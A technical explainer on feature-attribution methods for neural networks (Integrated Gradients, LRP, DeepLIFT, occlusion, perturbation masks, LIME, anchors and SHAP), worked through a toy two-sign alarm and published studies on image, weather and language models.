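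A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output to within about 5%. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed between 100 and 1,000. For the alarm, 20 steps give scores of (0.3, 0.6), which add up to 10% less than the total change. With 50 steps, the scores are (0.32, 0.64), and the gap shrinks to 4%.

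Other networks need fewer steps. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a weather model, using the long-term average of each weather variable as the baseline. For the 50 predictions with the largest errors, four steps accounted for a median of 96% of the change in output. Some predictions missed the 5% target, and the researchers suggest eight steps for users with a fast enough computer.

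The choice of baseline can matter more than the number of steps. A feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of 0, so with a black baseline, a black dog would disappear from the heatmap however important it was. If the alarm's baseline were (0, 1), with the second sign already present, the level would be 1 at both ends and both scores would be 0. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero. For images, noise would also qualify, but they say black may give cleaner outlines.

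### Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that tests on real networks could not show whether a strange heatmap came from a bad method or a bad network. They therefore began with axioms, properties that any attribution method should have.

**Completeness** means that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

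Σ_i a_i = f(x) − f(x′)

For the alarm, the scores must add up to 1. This gives their size a meaning, but it is a weak requirement. A heatmap that divides the output equally among all pixels satisfies it, and so does one that assigns all of the output to the first pixel, as Montavon and colleagues point out about a similar property.

**Sensitivity** concerns an input and a baseline that differ in only one feature. If their outputs differ, that feature must have a non-zero score. The plain gradient breaks this axiom at (0, 1), where the second sign alone has raised the alarm from 0 to 1 and the slope is 0. Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one feature has changed, its score must equal the whole difference. (The Field Guide's version omits the condition that only one feature differs. Read literally, it would require a non-zero score for every feature that has changed, including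 irrelevant ones.)

**Implementation invariance** means that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same scores. LRP's answers for the two forms of the alarm break it. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for both forms, but Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a pair of networks on which it fails:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The functions f and g always give the same output. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both output 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, whereas Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's attributions differ because multipliers over large steps, unlike true slopes, depend on the intermediate quantities a program uses to calculate the output.

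| Method | Alarm scores at (1, 1) | Completeness | Implementation invariance | User's choices besides the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | No | Yes | None |
| Grad-CAM | Needs a convolutional layer | No | No | Layer |
| LRP, basic rule | (1/3, 2/3) or (0, 0) | Only if constants absorb nothing | No | Rule for each layer |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1/3, 2/3) | Yes | No | Baseline and rule |
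| Integrated Gradients | (1/3, 2/3) | Yes | Yes | Baseline and number of steps |

The argument for implementation invariance is that scores should not reflect accidents of design or training. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), scores from a method that lacks this property may carry information about the architecture. But two networks may produce the same outputs by different routes, and the axiom requires them to receive the same scores, so the scores cannot explain how a network arrives at its output. The axiom suits a user who wants to know which inputs mattered, but it is a drawback for an engineer who wants to know what happens inside the network.

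The axioms do not single out one method either, because any steadily rising path from baseline to input yields a method that satisfies all three. If the path for the alarm raises the first sign fully before the second, the scores are (1, 0), and the opposite order gives (0, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Averaging the scores over all the orders, which gives Shapley values, also treats them alike and gives (1/2, 1/2) for the alarm.

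The function min(x1, x2) outputs the smaller of two signals. Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule both assign the entire score to the smaller signal. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs are relevant, and they added another rule, RevealCancel, to handle such cases. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. That seems right as long as nobody has said what the scores are for.

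### What the scores leave open

The scores divide up the rise from the baseline and do not predict what happens when one feature changes. The second sign scores 2/3, but removing it would leave the alarm at 1 rather than lower it by two thirds, because the first sign is enough. The alarm would also stay at 1 if only the first sign were removed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls confusing attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

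The scores also show little about how the features combine. Another device, with the level x1/3 + 2·x2/3, would have the same scores of (1/3, 2/3) at (1, 1). Removing its second sign would lower the level to 1/3. This device needs both signs to reach its maximum, while the first device needs only one, and it can be either. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

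On photographs, the corresponding limit is that a heatmap marks a region without showing what the network recognised there. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities for the two animals fell almost to zero, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat. The researchers present this as evidence that their method is robust, but a user who saw only the "boxer" heatmap could easily conclude that the network had recognised the dog.

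### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

Even so, knowing which parts of an image a network uses can be enough to reveal a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on validation pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Grad-CAM showed that the network was using faces and hairstyles. It also misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers checked the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

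They added male nurses and female doctors to the training data, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. The heatmap alone would not have established that gender was the problem, because a face also shows age, expression and whether someone is wearing a surgical mask. The pattern of errors and the counts pointed to gender, and the retraining supported this.

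Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues name such networks after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions, and could not answer without seeing their face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

Integrated Gradients has exposed similar faults outside photography. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the word "charles" pushed the prediction towards yes or no. In a chemistry network, several atoms of a molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours, because a design flaw made atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute equally. This fault could be found without knowing the true explanation, since the identical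 scores were themselves suspicious.

Lucatelli and colleagues examined a poor rainfall forecast for Hurricane Laura, six hours after it made landfall in August 2020. Pressure patterns and temperatures at high altitude scored highest, while moisture and wind, which are known to drive rain, scored low or did not make the top ten. They suggest that their coarse-grained model may be linking rain to large-scale circulation instead of the relevant physical processes. They have not tested this by changing the data or retraining, as Selvaraju and colleagues did, and they describe such results as evidence that is not conclusive.

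### Language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. The methods score every number, and adding up a token's scores gives one value to display as a colour. Choosing which output to explain is harder, because the model chooses each new token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and most of what raises the model's score for one word also raises its scores for similar words.

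Contrastive attribution deals with this by explaining a difference between two scores. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used it to investigate why language models fail on standard benchmarks. They looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong and for an alternative that would have put it right. They then explained

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

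where ℓ is a token's score before softmax. Positive values mark words that favoured the mistake, and negative values mark words that favoured the correct alternative. To calculate them, the researchers used AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for the attention layers of transformers.

In one example, a user asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, began with "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against that comma, but its score was not negative. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the score was clearly negative.

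Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures in following instructions, agent tasks, mathematics and programming. They analysed only the roughly one-fifth in which substituting the alternative token corrected the answer. In most of these cases outside mathematics, the researchers could identify a likely reason for the failure from the heatmap alone. The most common reason was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. The people making these judgements already knew the right answer, although two authors checked the judgements independently. The stronger evidence is that masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to make the model abandon the wrong token.

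The researchers also compared models of different sizes on the instruction-following failures. As size increased, the instructions' scores became more negative, especially where the larger model corrected the mistake. They take this as a sign that larger models attend more to the instructions. But part of the change may come from how the scores are calculated. They add up to roughly Δℓ, so some of them must be negative when a larger model favours the right token and Δℓ becomes negative.

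Mathematics was much harder to explain. In one case the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. A heatmap over the prompt could not show how the calculation had gone wrong, and tracing relevance through the layers did not explain it either. The researchers suspect they would need to follow individual units.

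## Removing parts of the input and watching the output change

The best evidence for the language-model heatmaps of Tan and colleagues came from masking the highest-scoring words and running the model again. Perturbation methods begin with that step and score each part of the input by how much its removal changes the output:

score of part R = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

The simplest removal methods need no access to the model's weights, and their scores measure actual changes in the output, whereas a gradient only predicts the effect of a very small change. The user has to choose which parts to remove together and what to replace them with, and both choices can greatly change the resulting scores.

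### Sliding a grey patch

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion alongside deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The user covers a square of a photograph with grey, runs the network, records how far the probability of the correct class falls, and moves the square along. Once the square has crossed the whole photograph, the drops form a heatmap.

Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the most probable class at each position of the square. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, this was "pomeranian" at most positions but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the class probability was most sensitive to a wheel. A deconvolution picture of that map would have highlighted a part of the car that mattered less to the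 classification.

The number of model runs depends on how far the patch moves each time. In a 224 × 224 image, a 16-pixel patch moved 8 pixels at a time has (224 − 16)/8 + 1 = 27 positions in each direction, so the heatmap takes 27 × 27 = 729 runs. Moving the patch one pixel at a time takes 209 × 209 = 43,681. At 100 images per second, the first heatmap takes about 7 seconds and the second about 7 minutes. The size of the patch has little effect by itself, although Ras and colleagues warn that smaller patches take longer. An 8-pixel patch moved 8 pixels at a time needs 784 runs.

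### Backup features hide each other

At (1, 1), removing either sign alone leaves the alarm at its maximum, so single removal gives each sign a score of 0. Removing both drops the alarm to 0, but single removal misses this effect because either sign is enough to keep the alarm at its maximum.

The zeros are correct, but they only measure what would happen if one sign alone were missing. They also distinguish the alarm from the device with the level x1/3 + 2·x2/3, for which single removal gives (1/3, 2/3). Integrated Gradients could not tell the two apart. But (0, 0) does not mean that neither sign mattered. Features that only work together cause the opposite problem. With min(x1, x2) at (1, 1), removing either feature drops the output from 1 to 0, so the scores are (1, 1) and add up to twice the output.

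Real networks can also rely on the remaining evidence when part of an image is removed. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, removed a zebra's head from a photograph of two zebras. The probability of "zebra" fell by no more than 0.01 in any of five well-known image networks. This redundancy can make irrelevant regions look important. In a picture of a tiger, removing part of the tiger barely changed the network's output, so the small drops from removing grass stood out on the heatmap.

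To fix this, Gu and Tresp run the network on each patch alone and divide any shortfall from the full output among the other patches. For max(1, 1, 0), this gives sensible scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0), but the result depends on the third, inactive feature. With the alarm's two signs, either one alone produces the full output, so there is no shortfall to divide and the formula gives (0, 0) again.

Removing parts in pairs would show when one part backs up another, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An image cut into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and 2^196 subsets. SHAP averages each feature's effect over all subsets of the other features, usually estimating that average from a sample. Other methods search for one informative subset.

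### Erasing words and hidden dimensions

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) deleted a word from a text, or set one dimension of a word vector or hidden layer to 0, and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the network did better without them. Two examples from film reviews were "lacks", in a sentence praising what a film had in place of originality, and "skip", in a sentence advising readers to skip work and see the film. The network had apparently treated both words as criticism regardless of context.

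In GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, one of the 50 dimensions dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the network, another dimension became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop. A high erasure score therefore shows that the tested network relies on a dimension, but another network might do the task just as well without it.

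To deal with combinations, they looked for the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the label L of a text e:

min |D| such that L(e − D) ≠ L(e)

Trying every subset of a 120-word hotel review is impossible, so a second model was trained by reinforcement learning to choose which words to remove. If the label changed, its reward was one divided by the number of words removed; otherwise it was zero. In the alarm example, the smallest set whose removal changes the output contains both signs, so this approach finds the backup sign that removing one at a time misses.

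### Learning the smallest mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a small image region whose deletion makes the class score collapse. Their mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and the program looks for

m* = arg min_m λ·‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The first term adds up the amount of deletion over all pixels and multiplies it by λ. In the second, Φ(x₀; m) is the image after deletion and f_c is its score for class c. With a constant fill μ₀, for example, Φ(x₀; m) = m·x₀ + (1 − m)·μ₀.

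For the alarm, with a fill of 0 and λ = 0.1, deleting nothing costs 1, deleting one sign costs 1.1 and deleting both costs 0.2. The best mask deletes both. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the reverse task, which is to keep as little as possible while preserving the score:

m* = arg min_m λ·‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Here the best mask keeps only half of the second sign, which is enough to bring the alarm to 1. This is consistent with the other mask, because stopping the alarm requires removing both signs.

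The program finds the mask by gradient descent. This version needs the network's gradients, so it won't run on a model that only returns outputs, although Fong and Vedaldi call the method model-agnostic. A search that began with the complete input would never delete anything, because the alarm's slopes are 0 at (1, 1). Fong and Vedaldi begin with a blurred circle in the middle of the image, large enough to remove 99% of the score.

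A search this flexible can also cheat. Some masks drew swirls along the rim of a cup, or sharp marks in the sky next to a pole, which confused the network without deleting the object. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi changed the objective to

min_m λ₁·‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂·Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ), m))]

The new middle term penalises abrupt changes in the mask around each pixel u, and β sets how heavily large jumps count. The last term averages the score over small random shifts τ of the image, so the mask can't depend on exact pixel positions. They also learned the mask on a coarse 28 × 28 grid and then enlarged it. The search took 300 steps, fewer than the 729 runs in the occlusion example, though each step includes a backward pass.

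One mask for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each by hand and confirmed that blurring the spoon lowered the class score more. They then looked at some training images for the class, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

### Averaging over likely replacements

Prediction difference analysis, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008, does not commit to a single fill. It tries many values for the missing feature and averages the predictions, giving likely values more weight:

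p(c | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_v p(xᵢ = v | x₋ᵢ) · p(c | x₋ᵢ, xᵢ = v)

Here x₋ᵢ stands for all the features except feature i, and v runs over its possible values. The score is the weight of evidence,

WEᵢ = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x₋ᵢ), where odds = p/(1 − p)

If hiding a feature lowers the probability of a class from 0.9 to 0.8, the odds fall from 9 to 4 and the score is about 1.17. A negative score means the feature is evidence against the class.

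Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted the method to images. They replaced patches of 10 × 10 pixels, because losing a single pixel should hardly change a network's output. For each patch, they drew ten replacements from a simple statistical model of the surrounding pixels. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 46,225 patch positions, which require 462,250 model runs. On a graphics processor, one image took about 30 minutes with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG-16.

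Likely replacements can also produce misleading scores. Suppose the two warning signs always occur together, and the alarm is wired only to the first. When the program hides the first sign, it uses the second to fill in the first as present. The output doesn't change, so the only sign the alarm uses scores 0. Zintgraf and colleagues regard a lower score for predictable pixels as an advantage, since such pixels are redundant. That makes sense for someone studying the information in an image, but it would give the wrong answer to an engineer checking the alarm's wiring.

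### When the altered input looks like nothing in the training data

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) warns that filling the removed region with a constant value can produce images outside the training distribution, where a network's predictions are unreliable. Few training photographs contain a grey square, for example, so the score may drop because the image is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost.

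A fill can also remove too little. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) took a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. They divided it into segments and covered all but one. When they filled each covered segment with its own average colour, the probability was still 77%, probably because slight colour differences preserved the outlines. When they used black, it was 9%. Black hid more of the dog, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall was caused by the black itself.

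| Fill | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or another solid colour | Cheap and easy to repeat | Sharp edges, and the network may associate the colour with a class |
| Blur | Fewer sharp edges | Leaves large shapes and colours visible |
| Noise | Hides fine detail | Strong contrasts can trigger errors |
| Generated fill | Looks like a real photograph | May put the object back, and adds a second model |

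Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur because constant colours and noise more easily created misleading contrasts. Inpainting uses an image model to fill the gap with a plausible background. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends inpainting because it keeps the altered image close to the training data.

Generated fill does not always remove an object completely. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports that segments often leave a thin border of the object behind, which gives the image model a clue about what to paint. Widening the mask by a few pixels removed some rose hips completely, and the classifier's confidence then fell considerably. Generated fill probably suits photographs best, provided the user looks at the filled images before trusting the scores. Retraining the network on altered images would make them familiar, but it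 would also produce a different network from the one being explained.

The same problem arises with text, where a control experiment can measure it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Rewording one sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the gender-swap result is not by itself evidence of gender bias. When Yang and colleagues applied such controls to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. A test on job biographies still showed clear gender bias after the controls were applied. An equivalent control for photographs would be to cover a patch of empty background of the same size.

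### Language models

With a language model, the user can delete part of a prompt and count how often the answer changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) samples five answers to a puzzle about workers after each deletion. Removing the requirement to convert the units changed all five answers. Removing the size of the puzzle and the workers' speeds changed only one, even though this made the puzzle unsolvable. The model defaulted to small numbers, and four of its five guesses matched its original answer, so a low count can be a coincidence.

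Changes in probability are more sensitive than counts of changed answers, but they can mislead when the answer is a sentence. If the model expresses the same idea in other words after a deletion, the probability of the original wording falls sharply. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) warns that a method can wrongly count this drop as a loss of information.

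In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families as they reasoned step by step. They deleted one earlier word at a time and checked whether the model's first choice for the next word changed. When it did, they asked the same model whether deleting that word would make a difference. The model wrongly answered no for 11% to 80% of these words, depending on the model and the question set.

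In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which made "significant", at 12.1%, the most likely word. The two candidates had already been close, and the deletion may also have made the sentence ungrammatical. A harmless edit might have had the same effect, so a flip like this is weak evidence that the model used "and" in its reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues then scored each word of the prompt by how much deleting it changed the average log-probability of the whole response. They suppressed the most influential word that the model had classified as irrelevant and generated a new answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the smallest model's accuracy from 72.3% to 81.2%. When they suppressed the most influential word whether or not the model had classified it as irrelevant, accuracy fell to 44.2%, so deletion scores alone did not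 distinguish useful words from distracting ones. The most plausible explanation for the drop is that the suppressed word was often a number the calculation needed.

Language models also allow a version of prediction difference analysis that needs no separate model to supply the replacements. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by the probability the language model assigns it at that position. They tried this on eight small models and seven prompts. One model gave a muddled answer to a prompt that began with "Passage", and the scores suggested that "Sentence" would suit the model better. Making that change produced a more coherent answer.

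This method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Using an open model as a stand-in is risky. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared models on yes-or-no questions by deleting parts of the prompts. For every pair, the models agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers. The median agreement score was 0.451 for sentences, and agreement fell to 0.168 for single words. It is better to run the deletions on the closed model itself and count the changed answers, even though counts are cruder than probabilities.

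## Fitting a simple model around one prediction: LIME, anchors and SHAP

LIME and SHAP usually hide random combinations of the input's parts, run the network on each altered input and fit a simple model to the outputs. The coefficients of this surrogate model are the explanation. They hide combinations because removing one part at a time misses features that can substitute for each other, and they sample at random because testing every combination takes too many runs.

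### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for classifiers of any kind. To explain one input x, the program works as follows:

1. Split the input into units that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of a photograph (patches of similar neighbouring pixels).
2. Draw random masks. A mask z′ has a 1 for every unit that stays and a 0 for every unit to hide.
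3. Build the altered input z for each mask, by deleting words or greying out patches, and run the network on it.
4. Weight each altered input by its closeness to the original: π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model g to the outputs, using at most K units.

The objective is

ξ(x) = arg min_g L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π_x(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

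L is the weighted error of the surrogate and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ω is infinite for any model with more than K units, which rules such models out. Finding the best K units exactly would take too long, so the program picks them with Lasso, a type of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then calculates their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about 10 minutes.

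Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. In one explanation, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers confirmed the problem by checking the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

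### How the user's choices change the result

The user chooses the units, the way to hide them, the distance D, the width σ, the number of samples and the limit K. The width is especially awkward because, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes, it affects how stable and reliable the results are but is hard to tune when there are many features.

The alarm shows how much the weighting matters. At (1, 1), there are only four masks, so we can run them all, hiding a sign by setting it to 0. The alarm is at 1 with both signs, 1 with either sign and 0 with neither. If the four masks count equally, the best linear model is

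g = 0.25 + 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2

Its R² is 2/3, which means that it accounts for two thirds of the variation in the outputs. Now suppose that the full input has a weight of 1, each input with one sign hidden has 0.5, and the empty input has 0.1. The best model becomes

g = 0.67 + 0.2·z1 + 0.2·z2

The alarm is the same, but the coefficients have fallen by more than half. The signs' effect appears only in the empty input, which now has little weight. If that weight were zero, both coefficients would be 0, as they are when we remove one sign at a time. The weighted R² is only 0.3, so a user who checks it will see that the linear model fits badly.

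Both versions give the two signs equal coefficients, although the second sign counts double. The masks switch each sign fully on or off, so LIME never tests a sign at 0.3.

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, found that a coefficient can change sign depending on the size of the region sampled. They trained a neural network to separate two crescents of points, drew 2,000 random points from a circle around one input, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's predictions. The first feature's coefficient was positive for the largest circle and negative for the smaller ones. The surrogate generally matched the network better as the circle shrank, but described a smaller region. They propose fitting surrogates at a range of sizes. If a coefficient keeps its sign across that range, the user has more reason to rely on it.

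Weighting cannot make up for unsuitable units. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME cannot explain this by hiding patches, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. The problem is less obvious in tables, where LIME's software divides each numerical column into quartiles by default, as Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. The coefficient for a 40-year-old applicant's age therefore describes the effect of being in the applicant's age quartile, and cannot show the effect of being one year older.

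### Can one LIME model serve similar inputs?

Sokol and Flach point out that LIME's masks for a photograph or text are valid only for the input they came from. One LIME model therefore can't be shared across similar photographs or texts, contrary to the suggestion by Ras and colleagues that it can serve a set of similar inputs.

In a table the columns stay the same, so an old surrogate can be applied to a new row, but it may not fit. For example, a linear model fitted to small changes in the alarm's two signs would have coefficients of 1 and 2 around (0.1, 0.1), but both would be 0 around (1, 1). The Field Guide warns that it is unclear whether a LIME explanation applies to an unseen input. To check the old surrogate, the user would have to sample around the new row, run the network and measure the fit again. Fitting a new surrogate to those samples would then take almost no extra computation.

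### Anchors

LIME's explanations don't show where they stop applying. In a review containing the words "not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive coefficient, and a reader could wrongly expect "not" to be positive in other reviews too. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the linear model with an if-then rule: if the review contains "not" and "bad", the network will almost always predict "positive", whatever the other words are. Two numbers describe such a rule A:

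precision: prec(A) = E_{D(z|A)}[1(f(z) = f(x))]

coverage: cov(A) = E_{D(z)}[A(z)]

D is the distribution from which the program draws altered inputs. Precision is the proportion of the altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction from the network as x. Coverage is the proportion of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer the qualifying rule with the largest coverage.

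The basic search for an anchor starts with an empty rule, which covers every input. It tries adding each condition that the input being explained satisfies, keeps the most precise candidate, and repeats until the estimates show with enough confidence that the rule's precision is high enough. It estimates precision by running the network on samples, drawing more of them for the leading candidates.

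In one test, a system that answers questions about pictures answered "dog" when asked what animal was in a photograph. The anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?", so it hadn't needed the rest of the question to get the animal right.

For the alarm at (1, 1), with the four masks equally likely, the empty rule has a precision of 3/4, which is too low. The rules "the first sign is present" and "the second sign is present" each have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2. The search returns one of these rules, so the user learns that the sign it names is enough to keep the alarm at 1, but not that the other sign is too.

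An anchor's precision is measured on altered inputs, so its usefulness depends on how realistic they are. For text, the program replaces words with similar ones, so the sentences stay coherent. For photographs, it superimposes another picture on everything outside the anchor. In the beagle example, this produced dogs underwater and in the sky, so a user can learn little about ordinary photographs from a precision of 0.95. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that predictions near a decision boundary may need longer rules, which usually cover fewer inputs.

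### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP replaces LIME's choice of weights with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. The members are now the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With M features, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M!]·(v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. Imagine that the features arrive one by one in random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i, so the score is the average effect of i's arrival over all possible orders.

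For the alarm, with (0, 0) as the baseline, whichever sign is added first accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2), as before.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients.
- **Symmetry:** features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores.
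- **Null player:** a feature that never changes v gets 0.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the formula and several existing attribution methods into one framework, which they named SHAP. They prove uniqueness from a slightly different list. It includes consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. These proofs take v as given, so two people with different definitions of v get different scores, and each set is the unique correct answer for its own v. (Uniqueness doesn't guarantee usefulness either, and a later theorem limits what complete and linear scores can reveal about a model.)

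Exact calculation takes 2^M values of v, which is 4,096 for twelve features and out of reach for a photograph with hundreds of patches. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own estimation method, therefore samples masks and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values when it uses every mask:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|)·|z′|·(M − |z′|)]

Here |z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of masks with |z′| features present. With four features, a mask with one or three present has a weight of 1/4, and a mask with two has 1/8. The full and empty masks have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match v exactly on both. LIME, by contrast, gives the empty mask the least weight because that mask is furthest from the input.

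(Readers of the Field Guide should know that its first version of the Shapley formula involves models retrained on each subset of the features, which is how an older method worked. KernelSHAP keeps the one trained model and fills in the absent features.)

| Model | Intercept | Each coefficient | Level with both signs | With one sign | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm itself | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
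| LIME, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| LIME, weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

KernelSHAP's surrogate is exact when both signs are present and when neither is, but it is wrong by half of the alarm's range when only one is present. Like Integrated Gradients scores, its coefficients do not predict what happens if one sign disappears. LIME with the smaller weights is the most accurate near the original input but badly wrong about the empty input.

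### What an absent feature means

Few models accept an input with a gap in it, so the user has to decide what "absent" means. Sarpong and Commey call this definition often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods. One option is a fixed baseline, such as the alarm's (0, 0). The two main alternatives use data:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal version fills in the absent features with values from random rows, regardless of the features that are present. The conditional version uses only values consistent with the present features. If the input is a man 1.95 metres tall and his weight is absent, the marginal version may fill in a child's weight, while the conditional version draws from the weights of people of his height.

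Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal version. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional values, the marginal version remains common because it is much simpler to compute and has an easy-to-use package.

The choice can completely change the answer. Suppose half of the records contain both warning signs and half contain neither. We can compare the alarm with two devices, one wired only to the first sign and one only to the second. All three output 1/2 on average, so each one's scores at (1, 1) must add up to 1/2.

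| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Device wired to the first sign | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Device wired to the second sign | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The conditional scores assign credit to the second sign even in a device that isn't connected to it. When the second sign is present, the first must be too, so learning that the second is present raises the expected level from 1/2 to 1. The marginal scores show which signs each device is connected to, but calculating them requires running the devices with one sign and not the other, a combination that never occurs in the records. A trained network may be unreliable on such inputs.

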